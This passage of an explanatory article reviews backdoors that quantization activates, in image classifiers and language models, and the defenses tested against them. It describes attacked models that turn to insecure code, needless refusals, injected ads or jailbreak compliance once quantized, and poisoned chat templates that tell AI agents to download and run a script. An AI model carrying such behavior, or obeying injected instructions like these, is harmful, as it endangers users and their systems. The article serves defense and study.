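QVec, which Yang and colleagues introduced in June 2026, is simpler. It quantizes the model once to find how far each weight moves, δ = Q(W) − W. It then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction and quantizes again:

W′ = W − αδ

The number α sets the size of the shift. In the toy layer, a weight of 0.16 rounds up by 0.04. With α = 0.5, QVec first lowers it to 0.14, which then rounds down to 0.1. A weight of 0.19 only moves to 0.185 and still rounds to 0.2. In general, for a step size s and a moderate α, the rounding reverses wherever

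|δ| > s / (2(1 + α)).

With α = 0.3, this covers every weight with an error above about 38% of a step, or 23% of the weights if the errors are evenly spread. With nearest rounding, QVec reverses the rounding of the weights with the largest errors, much as EFRAP does, although Yang and colleagues call their method fundamentally different from EFRAP and LAC. The main difference is that EFRAP uses sample pictures to spare weights that matter for accuracy, while QVec selects weights by error size alone.

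### Which of the three works best?

In their own tests, Li and colleagues found that EFRAP almost eliminated the 2021 backdoor. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, it reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.2% to 1.0% at 8 bits and from 100% to 2.1% at 4 bits. Clean accuracy rose slightly in both cases. At 4 bits, the success rate was below 1.5% on AlexNet, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2.

Yang and colleagues tested all three defenses against the same attack. The table gives their 8-bit results as attack success rate / clean accuracy, in percent. The QVec figures are for the setting that must preserve 98% of the model's original accuracy.

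| Network and pictures | No defense | EFRAP | LAC | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 98.2 / 90.2 | 23.9 / 93.2 | 9.2 / 93.4 | 0.4 / 91.5 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 96.6 / 88.4 | 47.5 / 91.4 | 9.7 / 92.3 | 0.4 / 90.6 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 96.7 / 86.4 | 1.3 / 88.3 | 1.3 / 88.2 | 5.2 / 90.3 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 99.7 / 60.3 | 6.8 / 61.0 | 7.3 / 61.0 | 1.5 / 58.4 |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 97.5 / 46.8 | 1.8 / 47.2 | 1.5 / 48.5 | 1.5 / 48.3 |

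QVec suppressed the backdoor clearly better than EFRAP and LAC on ResNet-18 and VGG13 at 8 bits. On MobileNetV2 with CIFAR-10, EFRAP and LAC did better than QVec, and the gap was wider at 4 bits, where the attack success rate was 1.5% with EFRAP, 1.3% with LAC and 14.3% with QVec. EFRAP and LAC also did better on VGG13 at 4 bits, where the rate with QVec was 10.1%. In the tables published by Yang and colleagues, the weak results for EFRAP and LAC are at 8 bits, although their text describes both defenses as inconsistent against this attack, "particularly under 4-bit settings".

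The two measurements of EFRAP on ResNet-18 at 8 bits, 1.0% and 23.9%, are hard to reconcile. Both groups averaged at least three runs, but each trained its own attacked models, which may account for some of the gap. Researchers also usually know how to get the best results from their own method. The ranking at 8 bits is uncertain until a third group repeats the comparison.

The defenses also differ in what the user has to supply. EFRAP needs about 1% of the data, without labels, and took seven minutes for a ResNet-18 on one graphics card. Li and colleagues used the same balance between EFRAP's objectives in all their main tests. QVec needs no training, but it needs a small labeled set to check accuracy for each value of α.

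QVec may need triggered pictures, although Yang and colleagues write that it doesn't. Their algorithm discards values of α that reduce accuracy too much, then picks the one with the lowest attack success rate, which can't be measured without the trigger. It is unclear whether they followed this step in the image tests. If they did, a 95% accuracy limit should never give a higher success rate than a 98% limit, because it permits every α that the 98% limit does. Yet for a different attack on MobileNetV2 and Tiny ImageNet at 4 bits, the rate was 12.9% with the 95% limit and 1.7% with the 98% limit. If they did use triggered pictures, a real defender should expect somewhat weaker protection.

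### Attackers who know the defense

An attacker who knows which defense the user will apply can train the model to withstand it. Li and colleagues tried this against EFRAP by training a backdoor to stay active even when every weight rounds the wrong way. The backdoor worked on 98.6% of pictures containing the trigger when they reversed the rounding of every weight, but on 1.7% with EFRAP, which reverses it for only some weights.

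Yang and colleagues tested QVec against an attacker who plants extreme values in each layer to enlarge the rounding steps. On CIFAR-10, QVec reduced the attack's success rate from 91.9% to 8.0% at 8 bits, but only from 50.1% to 20.3% at 4 bits. The extreme values also lowered the attacked models' clean accuracy to 61.2% at 8 bits and 53.1% at 4 bits, so few users would have deployed them.

Neither test is very demanding, because in both the attacker worked against a rough idea of the defense instead of including the defense itself in training, the way the original attack includes quantization. EFRAP and QVec have the best support against the 2021 attack as published, but their resistance to a well-prepared attacker is largely untested.

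## Do language models have the same weakness?

Many people run language models on their own computers, and most quantize the model first so it fits in memory. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built language models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once a user quantizes them. The user's request doesn't need to contain a trigger, because quantization itself activates the misbehavior.

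### Many models, one quantized form

In the earlier 4-bit example, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to 0.2, so anyone can move such a weight within that range without changing the quantized model.

The earlier toy neuron has three weights of 0.16 and stays off until rounding raises them to 0.2. A neuron with three weights of 0.24 already fires at full precision, and its weights also round to 0.2.

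A language model has billions of weights, and each has a range like this, so a huge number of full-precision models become the same model when quantized. Some of them may be harmless even if the quantized model is harmful, and the attacker releases one of these. The ranges could be too narrow for a harmless one to exist, so Egashira and colleagues had to show by experiment that they could find one.

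The joint training of 2021 had to balance two conflicting goals. In the 2024 attack, by contrast, the quantized model stays exactly the same as long as every weight remains in its range and the user picks a quantization scheme that the attacker planned for. Ma and colleagues, who had criticized joint training as unstable, had already used this two-stage idea on image classifiers. Egashira and colleagues present their work as an extension of it.

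The ranges are essential. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment on one model without keeping the weights inside them, the attack stopped working.

### What quantization did to the models

The experiments covered three quantization schemes in Hugging Face's Transformers library: LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits, and FP4 and NF4, which use 4. Hugging Face is a popular site for sharing models. Egashira and colleagues tried to plant three behaviors:

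- **Insecure code:** the model writes programs with security holes. The score is the share of programs in which an automatic checker finds no hole.
- **Over-refusal:** the model declines harmless requests and gives a plausible excuse.
- **Content injection:** the model mentions McDonald's in its answers.

The table gives the results in percent. Each attacked model had to misbehave under all three schemes.

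| Measure and model | Untouched, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, 8-bit | Attacked, FP4 / NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, StarCoder-1b | 64.1 | 79.8 | 23.5 | 25.7 / 26.6 |
| Secure code, StarCoder-3b | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8 | 7.2 / 5.6 |
| Secure code, StarCoder-7b | 78.1 | 77.1 | 12.7 | 19.3 / 16.1 |
| Secure code, Phi-2 | 78.2 | 98.0 | 18.5 | 17.9 / 22.2 |
| Refusals, Phi-2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 24.9 | 23.4 / 29.3 |
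| Refusals, Gemma-2b | 0.2 | 0.7 | 25.9 | 39.1 / 30.5 |
| McDonald's, Phi-2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.4 | 35.7 / 45.3 |
| McDonald's, Gemma-2b | 0.0 | 0.1 | 74.5 | 74.7 / 65.9 |

Three of the four attacked coding models wrote more secure code at full precision than the originals did, so they would have looked like an improvement in a security test run before quantization. Quantizing StarCoder-3b to 8 bits then cut the share of its code that was secure from 82.6% to 2.8%. Those figures apply only to the test tasks, which can easily lead to one of four security holes in Python, the same four that the training targeted.

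Egashira and colleagues don't report a security score for untouched models after quantization, which would have been the natural comparison. Ordinary rounding is still unlikely to have caused an 80-point drop, especially since the effect disappeared when they removed the limits on the weights.

General benchmarks changed little. StarCoder-3b solved 23.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, at full precision and 19.8% at 8 bits, compared with 20.2% for the original. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at about 25%, but guessing would give the same score, so it could not have fallen much. Phi-2's results are more informative. At 8 bits, its MMLU score fell from 53.8% to 51.1% and its HumanEval score from 48.7% to 43.6%, which a user could easily mistake for the normal loss from quantization.

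Microsoft's safety training did not protect Phi-3-mini either. The model mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of its answers at full precision and 72.3% at 8 bits.

When the 2021 image attacks failed, it was mostly at 8 bits, but for language models 8 bits was often the worst setting for the user. The shared quantized form helps explain the difference. Finer rounding gives the attacker less room to make the full-precision model look harmless, but it does not weaken a quantized model that is already harmful.

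Egashira and colleagues also suggest that models with larger weights are easier to attack, because larger weights cause coarser rounding and so wider ranges. Phi-2's ranges were almost twice as wide as StarCoder-1b's, and its security score fell by up to 80 points instead of 56. Keeping weights small during training might therefore help, but the evidence is a comparison of two models, and they did not test keeping weights small as a defense. They did not test models with more than 7 billion weights either, or schemes that use sample texts to decide how to round.

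Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, later repeated the attack on four newer models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. Quantization raised content injection from below 1% to between 16% and 38%, a weaker effect than in 2024. They also tested jailbreaks, in which the quantized model carries out harmful requests that the full-precision model refuses. The four models complied with none of the 150 harmful test requests at full precision and with 82% to 89% of them after quantization, averaged over the three quantization schemes.

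### Later attacks

Egashira and colleagues extended the attack in *Mind the Gap* (2025) to GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. In *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, Dong, Li and Guo (2025) planted unsafe behavior that appears after quantization and survives further training. Song and colleagues published a stronger variant in January 2026. In tests by Seo and colleagues, it produced content injection in 76% of answers from a quantized Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 22% for the 2024 attack. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (August 2026) extended the threat to machine translation, and *AGENTQ* (September 2026) extended it to agents, which are models that act by calling other software.

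The attack does not always hide the behavior in the full-precision model. When Seo and colleagues used the January variant to jailbreak Gemma-2-2B at 8 bits, the full-precision model already complied with 67% of harmful requests, so they left that case out of their comparison.

### Adding noise

Adding small random noise to the weights before quantization pushes some of them across a rounding boundary, so the user no longer gets the quantized model that the attacker prepared. Egashira and colleagues tested this on the Phi-2 model that writes insecure code after 8-bit quantization. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the quantized model's secure-code score from 18.5% to 97.5%, and its HumanEval score rose slightly, from 43.6% to 47.8%.

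Ten times less noise left the secure-code score at 32.6%, while ten times more removed the attack but cut the HumanEval score to 13.8%. The defense therefore depends heavily on the amount of noise. Egashira and colleagues also warn that noise may have side effects that benchmarks do not measure.

### Restoring the module outputs

ReQOR, which Seo and colleagues introduced in November 2026, leaves the quantized weights alone and corrects what they compute. It works on the model's modules, the layers that multiply their input x by a table of weights W. For each module, it measures how much quantization changes the output:

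c(x) = Wx − Q(W)x

In the toy neuron with three weights of 0.16, this difference is 0.48 − 0.6 = −0.12. Adding it to the quantized sum returns the sum to 0.48, so the neuron stays off.

ReQOR collects these differences while the quantized model answers 50 harmless prompts. Both versions of a module receive the same input, because otherwise the difference would also include errors from earlier modules. The output of a real module is a list of thousands of numbers, and the differences tend to follow a few recurring patterns across that list. ReQOR finds the main patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard technique for this purpose, and restores only those:

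repaired output = Q(W)x + P · c(x)

Here P keeps only the part of the difference that follows the chosen patterns. Since c(x) is a simple multiplication, the user can compute the correction once and store it as a small add-on. After that, the user no longer needs the full-precision model.

EFRAP, the defense for image classifiers, is also designed to keep Wx − Q(W)x small on harmless inputs, but by changing how the weights are rounded. ReQOR depends on the full-precision model being harmless, so it would not be expected to remove an ordinary backdoor that was already active before quantization.

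Which patterns were restored mattered more than how many. In three test cases, restoring the 32 strongest patterns in each module reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Restoring 32 random ones left it at 64%, 12% and 85%, not far below the 76%, 18% and 89% measured with no defense. Restoring just the single strongest pattern was enough in all three cases. This fits the earlier evidence from image classifiers that the harm comes from the direction of the rounding errors, not their overall size.

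Some of the mathematics already existed. Seo and colleagues prove that two existing methods for recovering lost accuracy, QERA-exact and EoRA, give the same correction under certain conditions. In a small test, QERA-exact stopped the attack as well as ReQOR did when it used the same text from the quantized model. Tools that engineers already use to improve quantized models may therefore also protect those models, if the tools are calibrated on the right text.

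The version of ReQOR with 32 patterns per module raised average memory use from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB. The full version, which restores every pattern it observed, needs 4.90 GiB. The same models take 9.74 GiB at 32 bits and would take about half that, 4.87 GiB, at 16 bits. Anyone with room for the full version could run the model at 16 bits without quantizing it, so the smaller version is the practical one.

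### How the defenses compare

On Qwen2.5-3B, full ReQOR cut the jailbreak success rate of the 2024 attack from 82% to 0%. The average MMLU score across all attacked versions of the model rose from 60.7% to 63.7%, close to the 64.4% at full precision. But random noise, QVec, QuantGuard and FlipGuard also cut the jailbreak success rate to 0%, so this result does not show which defense is better.

QVec, described earlier for image classifiers, shifts the weights against the rounding errors. FlipGuard changes the weights with the largest errors. *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, June 2026) presents QuantGuard, which optimizes how the weights round.

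The table summarizes tests by Seo and colleagues on four models, three attacks and three behaviors. The second column gives the highest success rate that any attack still reached when averaged over the three quantization schemes. The third gives the range of changes in MMLU score, in percentage points, compared with the undefended quantized models.

| Defense | Worst case, % | Change in MMLU | Outlier-based attack, % | What the defender needs |
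|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | – | 68.2 | – |
| Noise (0.001) | 10.9 | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7 | The right noise level |
| QVec | 6.2 | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6 | The right size of shift |
| FlipGuard | 33.1 | −2.9 to −0.4 | not reported | The right share of weights |
| QuantGuard | 63.0 | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4 | 1,000 harmless samples and an optimization run |
| ReQOR, 32 patterns | 11.8 | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9 | 50 harmless prompts |
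| ReQOR, full | 11.3 | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3 | 50 harmless prompts |

QVec had the lowest worst-case attack success rate but reduced the models' abilities the most. QuantGuard's 63.0% comes from a single case, a jailbreak of Gemma-2-2B, and in every other case it kept the success rate below 4%. FlipGuard failed more broadly. On each of the four models, at least one attack succeeded 19% of the time or more.

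ReQOR's worst case was over-refusal on Qwen2.5-1.5B with the January variant. At 8 bits, the full version still left a refusal rate of 30.7%, compared with 1.3% for QuantGuard and 3.3% for QVec. Against these three attacks, ReQOR's clearest advantage is preserving the model's ability, but it does not always give the best protection.

Seo and colleagues say that choosing settings for noise, QVec and FlipGuard requires feedback about the attack, which users can't get if they don't know what to look for. The selection step in QVec's published algorithm is consistent with this. But the objection looks weaker for noise, because the noise level that worked for Phi-2 in 2024 also worked reasonably well on all four models in their study, so a user could have adopted it without feedback. Seo and colleagues also ran QVec and FlipGuard at one fixed setting each, and both might do better with tuning.

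The defenses differ much more against the outlier-based attack, which Zhan and colleagues published in May 2026. This attack uses a few extreme weights to distort the list of values that the other weights can round to. Noise and QVec lowered its success rate by no more than ten points, QuantGuard did not lower it at all, and only ReQOR came close to stopping it. Seo and colleagues suggest that adjusting the rounding helps little when the available values are distorted. ReQOR avoids this problem because its correction does not have to fit those values.

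Zhan and colleagues published their attack before QVec, QuantGuard and FlipGuard appeared in June, so they can't have designed it to defeat those three, but it still defeated QVec and QuantGuard.

Nobody has yet tested ReQOR against an attacker who prepares for it. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might keep the differences small on harmless prompts, the only prompts ReQOR uses. This seems harder for behaviors that appear on ordinary requests, such as advertising, than for jailbreaks, which appear only on harmful requests. Seo and colleagues also designed ReQOR, and no other group has repeated their comparison.

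### Has anyone found such a model in circulation?

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF language models, with 2,428 downloads in total, but they used methods other than backdoors activated by quantization.

All five had a poisoned chat template, a small program in the model file that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. In three, whenever the user's message contained "What is", the template added a hidden instruction for AI agents to download and run a script. In the other two, the template made the model begin every answer with a command for the user to run. That command started a Windows trojan, which the attacker had appended to the file after the weights.

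According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them, and Düzgün also looked for extra data at the end of files. Neither check tested what a model's weights do, so the scan gives no evidence about whether quantization-conditioned backdoors are in circulation. Düzgün's cleaning tool rebuilds a model file with its weights unchanged, so such a backdoor would remain after cleaning.

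Other surveys of the site don't answer the question either. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, which covers about 157,000 GGUF models, also looked at templates. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI, a security company that works with Hugging Face, has examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues, but that total is not a count of models that change their behavior when quantized.

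Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB, which excludes many language models. Raising the limit would help catch trojans appended to model files, but harmful weights contain no malicious program for a virus scanner to find.

Many users also never see the full-precision model, because they download a GGUF file that a third party has already quantized. A volunteer who quantizes a model could unknowingly activate a backdoor and pass it on to thousands of people. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studied whether outsiders can check such files by repeating the quantization. None of the 198 popular GGUF repositories in the study recorded enough information to rebuild the files exactly. A proposed change to llama.cpp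 would make these checks easier by removing small differences between the results on different computers.

Rebuilding the quantized file exactly would expose a volunteer who tampered with it, but not a malicious original, because honestly quantizing that original produces exactly the file the checker expects. Liu and Tsai state that their method cannot detect this attack.

Detecting such a model requires quantizing it and testing it again, and general benchmarks are not enough. A security test of the quantized StarCoder-3b would have exposed the attack, but a user who checked only MMLU would have noticed nothing. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues urged model-sharing sites to test models after quantization, and wrote that such thorough evaluation was "entirely absent" from the sites at the time.
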